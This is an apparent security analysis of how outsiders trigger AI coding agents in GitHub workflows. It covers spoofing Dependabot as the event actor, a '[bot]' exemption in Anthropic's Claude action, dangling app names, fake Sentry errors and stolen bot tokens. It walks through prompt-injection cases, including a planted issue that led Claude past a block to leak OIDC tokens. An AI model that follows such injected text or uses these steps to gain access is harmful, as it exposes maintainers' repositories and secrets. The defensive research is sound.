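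On 19 March Boost Security's monitoring flagged aqua-bot for deleting tags and publishing releases unusually fast. In one repository the bot published seven releases in under three minutes. No workflow had run there that day, so the attacker must have created the releases by calling GitHub's API directly. Missing runs are a particularly useful clue when a bot is supposed to publish only through a certain workflow, because a release with no matching run is then wrong even if it looks normal.

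Signatures can provide similar evidence. When the attacker redirected the tags of Trivy's action, they copied the original commits' authors, dates and messages into the replacements, but the replacements lacked the signatures GitHub had added to the originals. Some were also dated years before their parent commits.

StepSecurity flagged the Cline release 14 minutes after it appeared. BeyondMachines says the clue was a missing provenance attestation, a signed record of the workflow and source code that produced a package. Rizwan says versions from 2.4.0 onwards include these attestations, so it is unclear how consistently earlier releases had them.

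All of these methods have gaps. GitHub's public event data does not record forced changes to existing tags, so a monitor that relies on it would have missed the changes to Trivy's action. The methods also have to work quickly, because the thief in the Trivy attack started using the token after only 19 minutes.

The attackers were also conspicuous. A thief who only wanted to instruct an agent could be much harder to detect, because one ticket in the bot's usual format and at its usual time might be enough. There would be no burst of releases or missing signature, and the first visible anomaly might be something the agent did.

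### Rotation and short-lived tokens

Rotating a credential means revoking it and issuing a new one. This ends a thief's access only if the old credential stops working. Cline had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. Cline now checks the credential itself, for example by testing that the revocation worked.

Accounts of Aqua's failure differ. While still investigating, Boost Security thought Aqua had probably never replaced aqua-bot's token, and Wiz also attributes the March attack to credentials that had not been replaced. ARMO says Aqua did replace the token but did not replace all its credentials at once, so the attackers may have seen the new ones. If ARMO is right, replacing every credential would not have been enough, because a thief with one working credential that can reach the place where new tokens are stored can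 collect the replacements as they arrive. A team facing such a thief has to revoke all the old credentials before it issues any new ones.

Short-lived tokens expire even if nobody notices the theft. The hackerbot-claw account also stole a workflow's built-in token from awesome-go, which could change the repository's contents. Cohen says the token expired after about an hour, although nobody knows whether the thief used it first. By contrast, an attacker still controlled aqua-bot about 20 days after the first theft.

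Datadog is replacing the personal access tokens and app keys stored in its workflows with credentials that each run requests when it needs them. The method uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), in which GitHub signs a statement identifying the running workflow. Another service checks the statement and issues a short-lived credential with narrow permissions. Cline now uses OIDC to publish to npm and keeps no long-lived npm tokens.

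An hour can still be long enough for an attack, since Cohen puts the February damage to Trivy, including the extension, at under 45 minutes. An attacker inside a run may also be able to request a new token. RyotaK (2026) demonstrated this in *Poisoning Claude Code* with the Claude action, which exchanges GitHub's signed statement for an installation token that can write to the repository. A planted issue led Claude to reveal the values that the run uses to request the statement. Anyone with those values could request the statement from outside the run and exchange it for their own token. Anthropic has fixed the flaws RyotaK reported and now removes such secrets from the environment of the programs that Claude starts.

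When a stolen token expires, the thief loses access to the bot's account, but anything the thief has already posted remains. A ticket filed a minute before the token expires stays in the queue under the bot's name, and an AI agent that picks it up the next morning will work on it with its own valid credentials. After a theft, a team therefore needs to revoke the token, take the bot off the agent's allowlist, and find everything the account posted while the thief controlled it.

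## Making an honest bot act for an outsider

An outsider can cause an event under a trusted bot's name without stealing its credentials, so the team that trusts the bot has no leaked credential to revoke. Many bots respond to comments from people outside that team, and many pass on text that strangers wrote. If an outsider can choose when such a bot acts, or what it acts on, the resulting event still carries the bot's name.

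Dependabot is the best-documented case. Anyone can turn it on in their own repositories, including forks of other people's projects. People steer it by commenting on the pull requests it opens, and one command, "recreate", makes it rebuild its branch from scratch. According to Boost Security's *Weaponizing Dependabot*, it is a target because teams trust it and want to automate whatever follows its updates, and because anyone can control it indirectly. Little of this is specific to Dependabot, so other public GitHub Apps with those properties could be open to the same attack.

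### How Dependabot's name ends up on an outsider's changes

Many workflows decide whether to run by comparing `github.actor` with Dependabot's account name. This field holds the account that triggered the event, though it is easily mistaken for the pull request's author. The two are the same when someone opens a pull request, but they can differ when another account updates it.

*GitHub Actions exploitation* (Vincent, 2024) first described how to exploit the difference. The outsider forks the target project and commits changes to the fork's main branch, including an outdated package for Dependabot to detect. Dependabot then creates an update branch on the fork from its main branch, so the update branch includes the outsider's changes. The outsider opens a pull request from this branch to the original project, where the workflow stops because the outsider's name is on the request.

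The outsider then asks Dependabot, in the fork, to recreate its branch. Dependabot replaces the branch with a fresh copy. The pull request in the original project follows that branch, so GitHub updates it too and records Dependabot as the cause. According to *Dependabot PR Comment Commands*, recreating a pull request overwrites any manual edits. The outsider's changes remain because they come from the fork's main branch.

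| Event in the original project | Event actor | Pull request's author | Check for Dependabot as actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider opens the pull request | Outsider | Outsider | Fails |
| Dependabot refreshes the branch on the fork | Dependabot | Outsider | Passes |

Dependabot does nothing improper here. The outsider owns the fork and is entitled to give Dependabot commands there, and Dependabot doesn't use any power to change the original project. It contributes only its name, which is enough where the name alone starts a privileged workflow. Under Gallo's four conditions, the privilege that Dependabot has and the outsider lacks is permission to start the run.

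### From the first description to the Kong attack

Vincent came to the trick through a workflow at Homebrew, a package manager, that used dangerous privileges to handle code from pull requests. Homebrew checked the pull request's author, and Vincent knew of no way to make Dependabot open a pull request in somebody else's repository. Spring Security, a Java library, had a similar workflow that checked the event actor instead. Vincent tried the trick on a copy of that repository, and the workflow merged Vincent's test file into the main branch. The spring-session and tRPC projects had the same weakness.

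Other researchers soon reused the method. *Release-Drafter To google/accompanist Compromise* (November 2024) applies it to Release Drafter, a tool for preparing release notes. Only a check that the actor was Dependabot kept strangers out of a privileged workflow there, and according to the write-up, that check would normally have been enough.

A real attack on the Kong Ingress Controller, which directs network traffic to applications, followed a month later. On 28 August 2024, three weeks after Vincent's article, Kong had changed one of its workflows to run on `pull_request_target`. It also added Dependabot to the accounts allowed to start the workflow, to test updates sooner. On 25 November an anonymous researcher warned the company about the trick. Kong replaced the repository's secrets and changed the workflow back, but missed some old, unused branches.

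On 23 December an attacker sent a pull request to one of those branches and stole a personal access token. About 22 hours later the attacker used the token to start protected workflows, and then published a copy of the controller containing a cryptocurrency miner. People downloaded it 202 times. Four users reported unusually high processor use on 29 December, and Kong confirmed the cause on 2 January. No AI agent was involved, but a team that lets Dependabot start an agent makes the same decision that exposed Kong.

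Boost Security extended the trick to workflows that neither merge nor run the outsider's files. Some workflows paste the name of a pull request's branch into a shell command, and the shell then runs any command hidden in the name. Dependabot's branch names follow a fixed pattern, and Dependabot stops updating a branch that someone renames directly. An attacker can get around both limits with GitHub's page for resolving merge conflicts, which can move a pull request to a new branch with a name of the user's choosing. Dependabot keeps updating the pull request there. In May 2025, participants at a hacking event found a second method. They set a branch with a hostile name as the fork's default, then told Dependabot to merge its update.

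In another attack that Boost Security describes, the attacker uses Dependabot's permissions as well as its name. Some projects let Dependabot merge into a protected branch without the approvals that people need. An attacker who can already write to the project's other branches pushes changes to one of Dependabot's branches and tells Dependabot to merge it. This closely resembles the case of Hardy's compiler, because Dependabot changes a branch that the attacker could not change directly.

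### What GitHub has closed

On 27 January 2026, GitHub removed five of Dependabot's comment commands: merge, squash and merge, cancel merge, close, and reopen. GitHub said it wanted to reduce confusion, improve reliability and move people to the platform's built-in tools, both when it announced the change in October 2025 (GitHub, 2025) and on the day of the removal (GitHub, 2026). It did not mention attacks in either notice.

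Removing the merge command stopped the second branch-name method, as Boost Security points out. It should also have stopped the attack on protected branches, which used the same command. But the basic trick never needed that command, and "recreate" still exists. Boost Security says the merge-conflict method also still works.

*First Week, First Hack* (de la Brosse, April 2026) describes using Dependabot's "recreate" command against `@img/colour`, a JavaScript package with more than 40 million downloads a week. The package's workflow rebuilt it for every Dependabot update, using a token that could write to the repository. The first attempt failed because de la Brosse was the event actor. After Dependabot refreshed the branch, the workflow ran the planted code and printed the token in its log. The maintainer fixed the problem within two days by switching the workflow to the ordinary `pull_request`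 event.

In June 2026 GitHub (2026) addressed part of the problem more directly by releasing version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard component for copying a repository's files onto the runner. In a `pull_request_target` workflow, this version refuses by default to fetch code from a fork's pull request, which would have stopped the `@img/colour` workflow before it ran anything. GitHub planned to add the refusal to older versions on 16 July but postponed it, according to a notice reproduced on GitHub's *Deprecation of Python 3.9 for Dependabot*.

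Workflows can still fetch the code with other tools, and maintainers can turn the protection off. The tRPC workflow would probably have remained vulnerable, because it sent GitHub a request to merge the pull request and didn't need to fetch its files. An outsider's text can also reach an AI agent without a checkout if the workflow puts the pull request's title and description in the prompt.

### The trick against an agent's allowlist

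Maintainers using Anthropic's Claude action can exempt particular bots from its write-access check with the `allowed_bots` setting. Wiz found that maintainers often exempt Dependabot, including in popular projects, and tested whether an outsider could exploit that exemption.

Wiz compared two runs of one workflow. In run 12, an ordinary user triggered the event, and the action stopped. In run 13, Dependabot triggered it after the researchers prompted the bot with the "recreate" method, and the action continued. Wiz calls the user and Dependabot the runs' "authors", but the trick changes the event actor, while the pull request's author is still the outsider.

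At Spring Security, an outsider only had to get past the check, because the workflow would merge whatever it received. With Claude, the outsider must also get the model to follow their instructions, and newer models often refuse. The outsider can put those instructions in the pull request's title and description, and possibly in many of its files. If the workflow loads files from the branch, those can include a `CLAUDE.md`, which Isbarov and colleagues found to be a more effective place for hostile instructions than the description.

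The trick is more dangerous when it triggers `pull_request_target` than when it triggers `pull_request`. Wiz lists `pull_request` among the events the trick can produce, but a `pull_request` run from a fork gets no secrets, so the agent would probably lack the model's API key and fail to start.

Wiz and Boost Security disagree about whether an outsider can use Dependabot to trigger workflows that start on comments. Wiz says an outsider can do this by giving Dependabot a command that makes it reply with information. Boost Security says an outsider cannot use a fork to make Dependabot cause a comment event in the original project. Boost Security's position seems more plausible for a comment on the fork's own pull request, because Dependabot would reply there and its reply would start only the fork's workflows.

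OpenAI's Codex action had a broader exemption. According to an early version of OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, turning on `allow-bots` let any app or bot skip the write-access check. That admitted Dependabot and apps that strangers had created. After Wiz reported its findings, OpenAI removed Dependabot from the trusted group. According to OpenAI's *Security*, `allow-bots` now covers only the account behind GitHub's built-in workflow token. Maintainers must name any other bot in a new setting, `allow-bot-users`, which does not accept a wildcard. Both settings appear in *Codex CLI in GitHub Actions*, a guide from May 2026.

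This protects teams that turned on `allow-bots` for some other purpose and never meant to admit Dependabot. A team that wants Codex to review Dependabot's updates will still add Dependabot by name. If the action then compares that name with the event actor, the outsider's refreshed pull request will pass, so the team needs to check the author separately. Anthropic responded by clarifying in its documentation that bots on the list do not need write access.

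### Which fields identify the author

GitHub has several fields that seem to identify who is behind an event. Vincent's article ends with a list of five and warns that they can identify different accounts. The table below draws on Boost Security's guidance and on zizmor, a program that scans workflow files for security mistakes.

| Field | What it identifies | Can an outsider make it show Dependabot? |
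|---|---|---|
| `github.actor`, `github.triggering_actor` and the event's sender | The account behind the latest event or run | Yes, by having Dependabot refresh the pull request |
| The actor fields in a `workflow_run` event, which starts one workflow after another | The account behind the earlier workflow | Yes, by using the trick on the earlier workflow |
| The name and email of a commit's author | Whatever the person making the commit entered | Yes, by entering Dependabot's details |
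| `github.event.pull_request.user.login` | The account that opened the pull request | No known way from a fork |

Checking an account's numeric ID instead of its name doesn't prevent this attack. The check can catch a different account with a similar name, but here the actor really is Dependabot, so the ID matches.

zizmor recommends the last field in the table for most users. Boost Security is more cautious and calls it safer only for events other than an update to an existing pull request. A likely reason is that the field records who opened the pull request and stays the same when somebody else adds commits. Someone with write access could push to a branch in the project's own repository after Dependabot had opened a pull request from it, and the author would still be Dependabot. A stranger with only a fork cannot do that.

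Maintainers can also require the branch to belong to the project's own repository. The example workflow in Boost Security's guidance on automatic merging requires this and requires Dependabot to be the author. De la Brosse suggests keeping the actor check and adding the repository condition. That condition would also have stopped the attack on `@img/colour`, because the branch was on a fork.

Another option is `dependabot/fetch-metadata`, an action that reads the details of a Dependabot update. Vincent often found workflows that checked the wrong field but still resisted the attack because they used this action, which does its own check of the pull request's author. In *ci*, RandomByte (2026) proposed replacing one project's actor check with an author check. RandomByte noted that a false Dependabot event would not have caused a merge even before the change, because `fetch-metadata` returns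 nothing for such an event and the merge step depends on its output. A workflow that starts an agent gets the same protection only if the agent's step also depends on that output.

### Bots that relay outside text

An author check doesn't help when the bot wrote the message but copied part of it from an outsider, as the contact-form bot did in the earlier example. The outsider doesn't need to time the bot's actions or confuse anyone about the bot's identity, because relaying outside text is part of the bot's job.

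Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software, provides a documented example. A website that uses Sentry includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. The key only allows people to submit reports, but anyone can copy it and submit false ones. In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* described how an attacker could use such a report to give instructions to a developer's agent.

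The attack starts when a developer asks the agent to fix unresolved errors. The agent fetches the error reports through Sentry's tool server, which returns the attacker's text along with Sentry's own. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the attacker formats the text to look identical to Sentry's standard template when the server returns it. The text therefore appears to be Sentry's advice on fixing the error. If the agent follows it, the agent runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

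Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations, which are potential targets of the attack. In its controlled tests, more than 100 agents acted on false errors. The tests are stronger evidence, but they don't give a success rate without the number of attempts. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore it.

In these tests a person started the agent, so there was no bot event to check. If a team let its monitoring bot start the agent for each new error, no developer would have to ask, and the attacker could choose when the agent runs as well as what it reads. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* quotes Tenet's explanation that the agent cannot verify whether a real crash produced a report. Confirming that the report came from Sentry would not show whether the crash was real, because false reports come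 from Sentry too.

#### What Dependabot copies into its pull requests

Dependabot also relays text. According to GitHub's changelog, it can fetch a package's release notes and changelog. It includes this text in the pull request's description to help reviewers judge the update. The package's maintainers write the text, and the project receiving the update may know nothing about them. Renovate's pull requests also include release notes.

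Agents already read these pull requests. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) suggested a daily task in which Copilot reviews open Dependabot pull requests, groups them by risk and recommends what to do next. A schedule starts that task, so a list of approved bots would not apply. Snyk audited skills.sh's *review-renovate* (2026), a set of instructions for agents that review Renovate updates, and flagged a route for prompt injection because the agent has to read third-party release notes and use them in deciding whether to approve an update. The audit does not report an attack.

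Attackers who control a package have also put hostile code in the package itself, which may do more damage than anything in its release notes. On 31 March 2026 someone published a malicious version of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* found a Dependabot commit adopting it in a public repository five minutes later. Bots opened 154 of the pull requests that GitGuardian could still examine, 111 of them from Dependabot and 30 from Renovate. Projects merged 95 of the 154, and bots merged 50 of those with no human involvement. In April, according to GitGuardian, Dependabot brought a malicious copy of the KICS security scanner into one victim's workflow, where it ran with access to the repository's secrets.

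Release notes could still be useful to an attacker. An agent reviewing an update may be the only safeguard against hostile code in the package, and an attacker could use the notes to tell it that the update is safe. Influencing the notes may also take less access than changing the code. Release notes that GitHub generates automatically list the pull requests merged since the last release, normally by title. Someone who contributes a harmless fix could therefore get a line of their own wording into the notes, if the maintainer doesn't edit it out. Dependabot might then copy that line into pull requests in every project that uses the package. Each would be a genuine Dependabot pull request from a branch in the project's own repository, so it would pass both the author check and the fork check.

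## Trusting an account because it looks like a bot

An outsider has to get Dependabot to act in order to use its name. If a trigger check is loose enough, the outsider can register a new bot instead. On 12 January 2026, RyotaK reported such a check in Anthropic's Claude Code action, which admitted any account whose name ended in "[bot]".

### The "[bot]" exemption

The action's permission check normally looks up whether the event actor can write to the repository. But if the actor's name ended in "[bot]", the code skipped the lookup and let the run continue.

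GitHub adds the `[bot]` suffix to apps' account names, and people cannot use square brackets in their usernames, so the suffix was good evidence that an account belonged to an app. The mistake was to also assume that an administrator had installed the app and therefore vouched for it.

Anyone can register an app, and RyotaK points out that an app can open issues and pull requests on any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. An outsider could therefore register an app, install it on their own repository with no special permissions, and use the resulting installation token to open an issue on the target. GitHub would name the app as the event actor, and the action would start Claude on the outsider's text. The action would have refused to run if the outsider had opened the same issue from a personal account.

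Programmers have a practical reason to write such exemptions, because GitHub's lookup for a person's access can fail when the account is an app. GitHub had this problem in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in GitHub Actions. According to GitHub's *Fix assertTrustedCheckoutRuntime for bot/app actors (Copilot, dependabot)* (2026), the lookup returned a "not found" error for the Copilot agent, so workflows could not fetch the code in Copilot's pull requests. The fix, which Copilot drafted, exempts bots from the lookup.

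GitHub's exemption is much narrower than Anthropic's was. It applies only after an earlier check confirms that the pull request comes from a branch in the same repository, where a stranger cannot push. The first draft of the exemption treated every "not found" error as proof that the account was an app. After a reviewer objected, Copilot changed the code to look for an ordinary user with the same name and refuse the request if one exists.

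### Why only one mode refused bots

The Claude action has two modes. In tag mode it responds to mentions of @claude, and in agent mode it runs a prompt the maintainers wrote in advance. Tag mode had a second check, which looked up the account's type on GitHub and rejected anything other than an ordinary user unless the maintainers had listed it in `allowed_bots`, so the permission check's exemption did little harm there. Agent mode had no second check, so the exemption was enough to let a bot start Claude.

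The difference probably arose because Anthropic saw the second check mainly as protection against loops. If Claude pushes a commit and the push starts Claude again, the cycle can keep repeating. In code it later added to agent mode, Anthropic commented that the check's purpose is to prevent such loops. Anthropic also had to widen the check to accept agent mode's event records, which suggests that its programmers originally wrote it for tag mode. And since agent mode exists for automated work, a rule that only people could start it may have seemed out of place.

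Anthropic's documentation described a stricter policy than agent mode enforced. In early August 2025, apps and bots could not trigger the action at all, according to Anthropic's security documentation. The `allowed_bots` option dates from 7 August, according to a file history from Anthropic (2025). By November, the documentation described refusing bots as a default "for security reasons" that maintainers could relax. The table compares that default with the code RyotaK examined, for a workflow with no exceptions set.

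| Event actor | Documented default | Tag mode | Agent mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with write access | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Person without write access | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| App installed on the repository | Refused | Refused | Admitted |
| Stranger's app, not installed | Refused | Refused | Admitted |

Maintainers who read the documentation and left `allowed_bots` empty had good reason to think they had blocked bots. Ordinary use would not have revealed the mistake, because a missing check causes no errors.

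### From a planted issue to write access

Once Claude was running, the outsider still had to get something valuable from the run. RyotaK's example is a workflow that sorted incoming issues in Anthropic's `claude-code` repository. Its prompt contained the number of a new issue and an instruction to fetch the text with a tool. Claude could also edit issues with another tool.

RyotaK wrote an issue that imitated an error message. Claude concluded that it had failed to read the issue, and tried to recover by following the instructions in the text. These led it to a Linux system file that lists a running program's environment variables, including any secrets the workflow has passed to it. Claude Code runs some simple file-reading commands without asking for approval. It blocks the obvious ways of reading this file, according to The Hacker News, but RyotaK found a way around the block. Claude then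 copied the variables' values into the issue, where the attacker could read them.

The most useful values were a web address and a token for requesting the signed OIDC statement that identifies a run. The action normally uses them as follows:

1. The run sends the token to the address, and GitHub returns a signed statement that names the workflow and its repository.
2. The action sends this statement to Anthropic's server.
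3. The server verifies the statement and returns an installation token for the Claude app on that repository.

An attacker who repeats these steps from another computer passes the server's verification, because GitHub's signature on the statement is genuine. The theft works only if the workflow has permission to request such statements, but Anthropic's standard workflow grants that permission because the action needs it to get the app's token.

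The installation token can change the repository's code, issues and pull requests. Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about whether it can also change workflow files. RyotaK reports that it can, and the November documentation lists that access among the permissions the app requests for features Anthropic has not built yet. But according to Anthropic's FAQ, the app lacks this access for security reasons. If RyotaK is right, a thief could have exploited a permission the app did not yet need, though write access to the code is serious on its own.

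The trigger check was meant to keep strangers' text away from Claude, and it mattered so much because the protections behind it were unreliable. RyotaK has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Microsoft (2026) separately found that the action could expose a workflow's secrets when Claude processed untrusted content from GitHub.

#### The action's own repository

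Anthropic ran a similar agent-mode workflow in the repository that holds the action's source code. An attacker who used the app trick there could have obtained a write token for that repository and added malicious code to the action. Other projects would then have run that code in their own workflows, with their secrets.

RyotaK's attack scenario ends with every repository that uses the action compromised, which is slightly overstated because a project that pinned the action to an exact commit would have been safe until it updated the pin. But Anthropic's examples refer to the action by the version tag `v1`, and someone who can write to a repository can often move its tags, as the attacker did with Trivy's action. Projects that followed the examples could have received the malicious code without changing anything.

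RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in test repositories, and The Hacker News reports no public sign that anyone used the route through Anthropic's repository to attack a live target.

Some workflows were open to strangers even without the app trick. The issue-sorting workflow in `claude-code` set `allowed_non_write_users` to admit every account, as did an example Anthropic published for others to copy. RyotaK reported this separately on 17 January. Attackers exploited variants of this misconfiguration, including in the Cline theft, according to RyotaK. The app trick threatened projects that had kept the stricter default and thought it protected them.

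### The fix and its side effects

Anthropic merged a fix for the app trick on 15 January and released it in version 1.0.30 of the action. RyotaK's timeline dates the fix to 16 January, four days after the report. The fix made agent mode run the same account-type check as tag mode, so the action now refuses unlisted bots by default in both modes.

Anthropic publicly described the change as a fix for loops. The description refers to an earlier complaint that users were getting banned because pushes kept restarting Claude, and it does not mention that a stranger could have exploited the gap. The loops were a real problem, and software companies often don't disclose a flaw until people have had time to update. But a maintainer who read the description in January would have seen little reason to update quickly.

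The fix also broke a legitimate workflow. A team that tests changes to BPF, a part of the Linux kernel that runs small programs safely inside it, used Claude to review code, and the reviews stopped working after the update. Ihor Solodrai traced the failure to Anthropic's change and wrote on 19 January that the team had "unknowingly relied on the bug". The team had never set `allowed_bots`, and its bots had been getting in through the same gap that a stranger's app could have used. Solodrai restored the reviews by listing the bots in `allowed_bots`.

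Between February and April, RyotaK found ways around some of Anthropic's later fixes, and Anthropic added several more. For example, it stopped publishing Claude's summary of each run by default and made the action ignore issues edited after the run was triggered. According to RyotaK, version 1.0.94 fixes all the reported flaws. Anthropic rated them 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale for security flaws, and paid RyotaK $3,800 plus a $1,000 bonus for the bypasses. RyotaK published the findings on 1 June.

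### Outsiders' apps on an approved list

The fix blocks bots that maintainers have not approved, but Wiz found two ways that maintainers can approve more than they intend.

A maintainer can set `allowed_bots` to an asterisk, which admits all bots. The code accepted even an app that a stranger had just registered, though a maintainer could reasonably read the setting as covering only bots that the project had installed. OpenAI's `allow-bots` setting had the same effect before OpenAI narrowed it.

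Anthropic kept the behaviour and later explained it more clearly. A June 2026 copy of its security documentation warns that the action does not check an allowed bot's permissions and that the bot doesn't have to be installed on the repository. If outsiders can trigger the workflow, using an asterisk to allow all bots lets anyone's app start Claude with a prompt its owner chose. Anthropic recommends listing individual apps instead.

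Wiz also found that if a name on one of those lists belongs to no app, an attacker can register an app under that name and the workflow will trust it. App names are unique across GitHub, so this doesn't work for a name already in use, such as Dependabot. Wiz gives the example of a workflow that trusts an app called `anthropics-internal-bot` when that name is free. It calls such entries "Dangling GitHub Apps", by analogy with dangling domains, which are web addresses that a system still relies on after their owner has given them up.

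A maintainer could create a dangling entry by misspelling a name or by adding an in-house bot to the list before registering it. An entry might also become dangling if a company deletes or renames the app and GitHub releases the old name. Wiz does not report how many real lists contain unclaimed names, so the problem could be rare. But attackers can find names to try in public workflow files, and trying one takes very little effort.

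### Class, identity and authority

These flaws come from treating three questions as one: whether the account is a bot (class), whether it is the particular bot the maintainers had in mind (identity), and whether that bot is entitled to start this agent in this repository (authority). The "[bot]" exemption checked only class and granted authority on that basis. A list of names comes closer, but a matching name establishes at most identity.

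#### Is the account a bot?

It can be hard to tell even whether an account is a bot. Copilot acts through a GitHub App, but the event actor in GitHub's bug report is "Copilot", without the `[bot]` suffix. A check based only on the suffix would classify it as a person.

A check of the account type can also mistake a bot for a person. The stolen Trivy account, aqua-bot, held a personal access token, so it was presumably a machine user, which is an ordinary user account run by software. It also had write access to Aqua's repositories. If one of them had run the Claude action with its default settings, the thief could have used the account to pass both the account-type check and the write-access check without aqua-bot being on any allowlist.

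Refusing every app is still a reasonable way to prevent loops, and it errs on the safe side if the team has no bots it wants to admit. Problems start when a check admits an account because of its class.

#### Is it the intended bot?

Suppose a company adds an in-house app to its list of trusted bots, later deletes the app, and forgets to remove the entry. A stranger then registers an app under the old name. The new account is a bot with a matching name, so a check that only compares names cannot detect the change of owner.

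Workflows that use GitHub's built-in token act under the same account name, `github-actions[bot]`, in every repository. The account is always GitHub's own, but its name shows only that some workflow acted. A check also needs to know which repository the workflow belongs to in order to tell whose workflow it was.

#### Does it have authority here?

Suppose a maintainer plans to adopt a popular testing service that runs through a GitHub App. The maintainer lists the app in `allowed_bots` but never installs it. The account is the bot the maintainer meant, but no administrator of the repository has given it any permissions. If one of the service's customers can get the app to open an issue in the repository, the Claude action would admit it.

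GitHub's Agentic Workflows would refuse it. They also let maintainers list bots that may start a workflow without the usual access, but a listed bot must be active on the repository, meaning that someone has installed it there. The same list therefore admits different accounts in the two systems.

Even if the maintainer later installs the testing app so that it can post results, that alone does not authorize the app to give instructions to an agent that can push code.

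### Names, numbers and installation records

An account name is weak evidence of identity because the owner chooses it and can change it. A workflow that lists a name trusts whichever account holds that name when the event occurs, which may not be the account the maintainer looked up months earlier.

GitHub also gives each account a numeric ID, which the owner cannot choose and which stays the same if the name changes. The workflow scanner zizmor recognises Dependabot's account by the number 49699333 and Renovate's by 29139614. If a stranger registers an app under an abandoned name, the new account gets a new number, so a check that compares numbers rejects it. According to GitHub's *Triggers*, Agentic Workflows also detect forks by comparing repository numbers, because renaming a repository does not change its number.

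But numbers are harder for people to use correctly, because an app has one number for its registration and another for its bot account. People confuse the two, so zizmor also checks workflow files for Dependabot's registration number, 29110. A check that compares the event actor with 29110 would reject the real Dependabot. It could also match an unrelated person whose account has that number, because GitHub numbers apps and users separately.

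Numeric IDs are also harder to review. Someone reading a workflow file can see that `renovate[bot]` means Renovate, but has to look up 29139614. The scanner zizmor can flag a risky comparison with any name that ends in "[bot]", but it checks numeric IDs against a fixed list of four, so it would miss the same mistake with another bot's ID.

Checking an account's number instead of its name does not help if the workflow reads the number from the wrong field. When an outsider gets Dependabot to refresh a pull request, the event actor's number is Dependabot's real one. zizmor therefore flags both the actor's name and the actor's number, and can replace either with the corresponding field for the author. The right field depends on the event, such as the comment's author for a comment or the issue's author for a new issue. If a workflow responds to several kinds of event, zizmor warns about the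 problem but does not offer an automatic replacement. Anthropic's standard Claude workflow responds to four kinds, so a maintainer who adds a bot condition there has to work out the right field for each.

An installation record shows that someone with control over the repository accepted the app and gave it particular permissions. An outsider can register an app and may be able to claim an abandoned name, but cannot install the app on someone else's repository. Checking for installation would have stopped the attack RyotaK found, even with the "[bot]" exemption in place, because the attacker's app was installed only on the attacker's own repository. It would also stop a stranger who claimed an unregistered name on an allowlist.

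Checking a bot's installation record would not have stopped the Dependabot attacks on projects that use Dependabot themselves, because the bot there is genuine and authorized. The check also doesn't help with machine users, which have no installation record. A team can check a machine user's account number and its access to the repository, but that access may be much broader than the bot's job requires, as it was for aqua-bot.

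## Refusing bots by default or letting them in

Every trigger check needs a rule for unanticipated bots. Permissive handling lets such a bot start the agent unless something forbids it, while default deny blocks the bot until someone adds a rule that admits it.

### Four policies

Each approach has two versions, which gives four policies:

1. Admit all events: start the agent, whoever the event actor is.
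2. Admit all bots: if the event actor is a bot, start the agent. If it is a person, start the agent only if that person has write access to the repository.
3. Admit listed bots: if the event actor is a bot, start the agent only if the account is on the allowlist. If it is a person, require write access.
4. Admit no bots: if the event actor is a bot, refuse. If it is a person, require write access.

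Permissive handling admits all events or all bots. Default deny admits either no bots or only those on an allowlist, and an empty allowlist admits none.

We can compare the policies using a public repository whose agent starts when a new issue or pull request appears. Renovate, a bot on the team's allowlist, opens a pull request. An app that a stranger registered the day before opens an issue, and another outsider opens one from a personal account.

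| Policy | Renovate's pull request | Unknown app's issue | Outsider's issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit all events | Starts the agent | Starts the agent | Starts the agent |
| Admit all bots | Starts the agent | Starts the agent | Refused |
| Admit listed bots | Starts the agent | Refused | Refused |
| Admit no bots | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Admitting all bots to a public repository undermines the write-access rule, because an outsider whose issue would be rejected can send the same text through an app. The rule then stops only people who don't know about apps or don't bother to use one.

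The policy makes more sense on a private repository. A stranger's app can't open an issue in a repository it can't see, so "all bots" roughly means the bots that the company has let in.

Anyone who lists Renovate as an allowed bot is assuming that nobody else influenced the pull request, so admitting listed bots is only as safe as the bots on the list. Anthropic's documented policy until August 2025 was to admit no bots, which avoids that risk.

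A bot's text can reach the agent even under a policy that admits no bots. If a maintainer mentions @claude in a discussion, the event actor is the maintainer, so all four policies start the agent. Claude may then read a bot's comment further up the page. Anthropic has separate settings that control whose comments Claude sees. One lists accounts to include, another lists accounts to exclude, and an account on both lists is excluded. Anthropic suggests excluding Dependabot and Renovate because they are noisy, which also prevents injected text from reaching Claude through their comments.

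By default, GitHub's Agentic Workflows filter content by author. In a public repository, according to GitHub, the agent sees only content from owners, members and collaborators unless maintainers change the threshold. A team that wants the agent to sort issues from anyone else has to turn the filter off.

### What current products do

According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the Claude action now checks for write access on issue and pull-request events, and it checks for bots on every event. The run fails if either check rejects the event actor.

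The table compares this with four other products. The details for the Claude action, the Codex action and Agentic Workflows come from their documentation as it stood between June and November 2026. Wiz and Wang et al. examined the other two and found no built-in check in either.

| Product | Who can start it by default | Settings that loosen the default | Wildcard | What a listed bot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
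| Claude action | People with write access | `allowed_bots`, `allowed_non_write_users` | Works for bots and for people | Neither installation nor write access |
| Codex action | Accounts with write access | `allow-bots`, `allow-bot-users`, `allow-users` | Works for people but not for bots | No write access; OpenAI's README mentions no installation rule |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Accounts with write access or a higher role | `roles`, `bots` | `roles: all` opens the workflow to every role | Installation, but not write access |
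| Gemini CLI action | Anyone who can trigger the workflow | None, as there is no check | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` action | Anyone who can trigger the workflow | None, as there is no check | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The Gemini entry may be out of date. Wang and colleagues write that the action "did not originally provide" a default check on callers and that its official example workflow was open to injection. Google has fixed the problem in the latest version, but it is unclear whether Google added a check to the action or only repaired the example.

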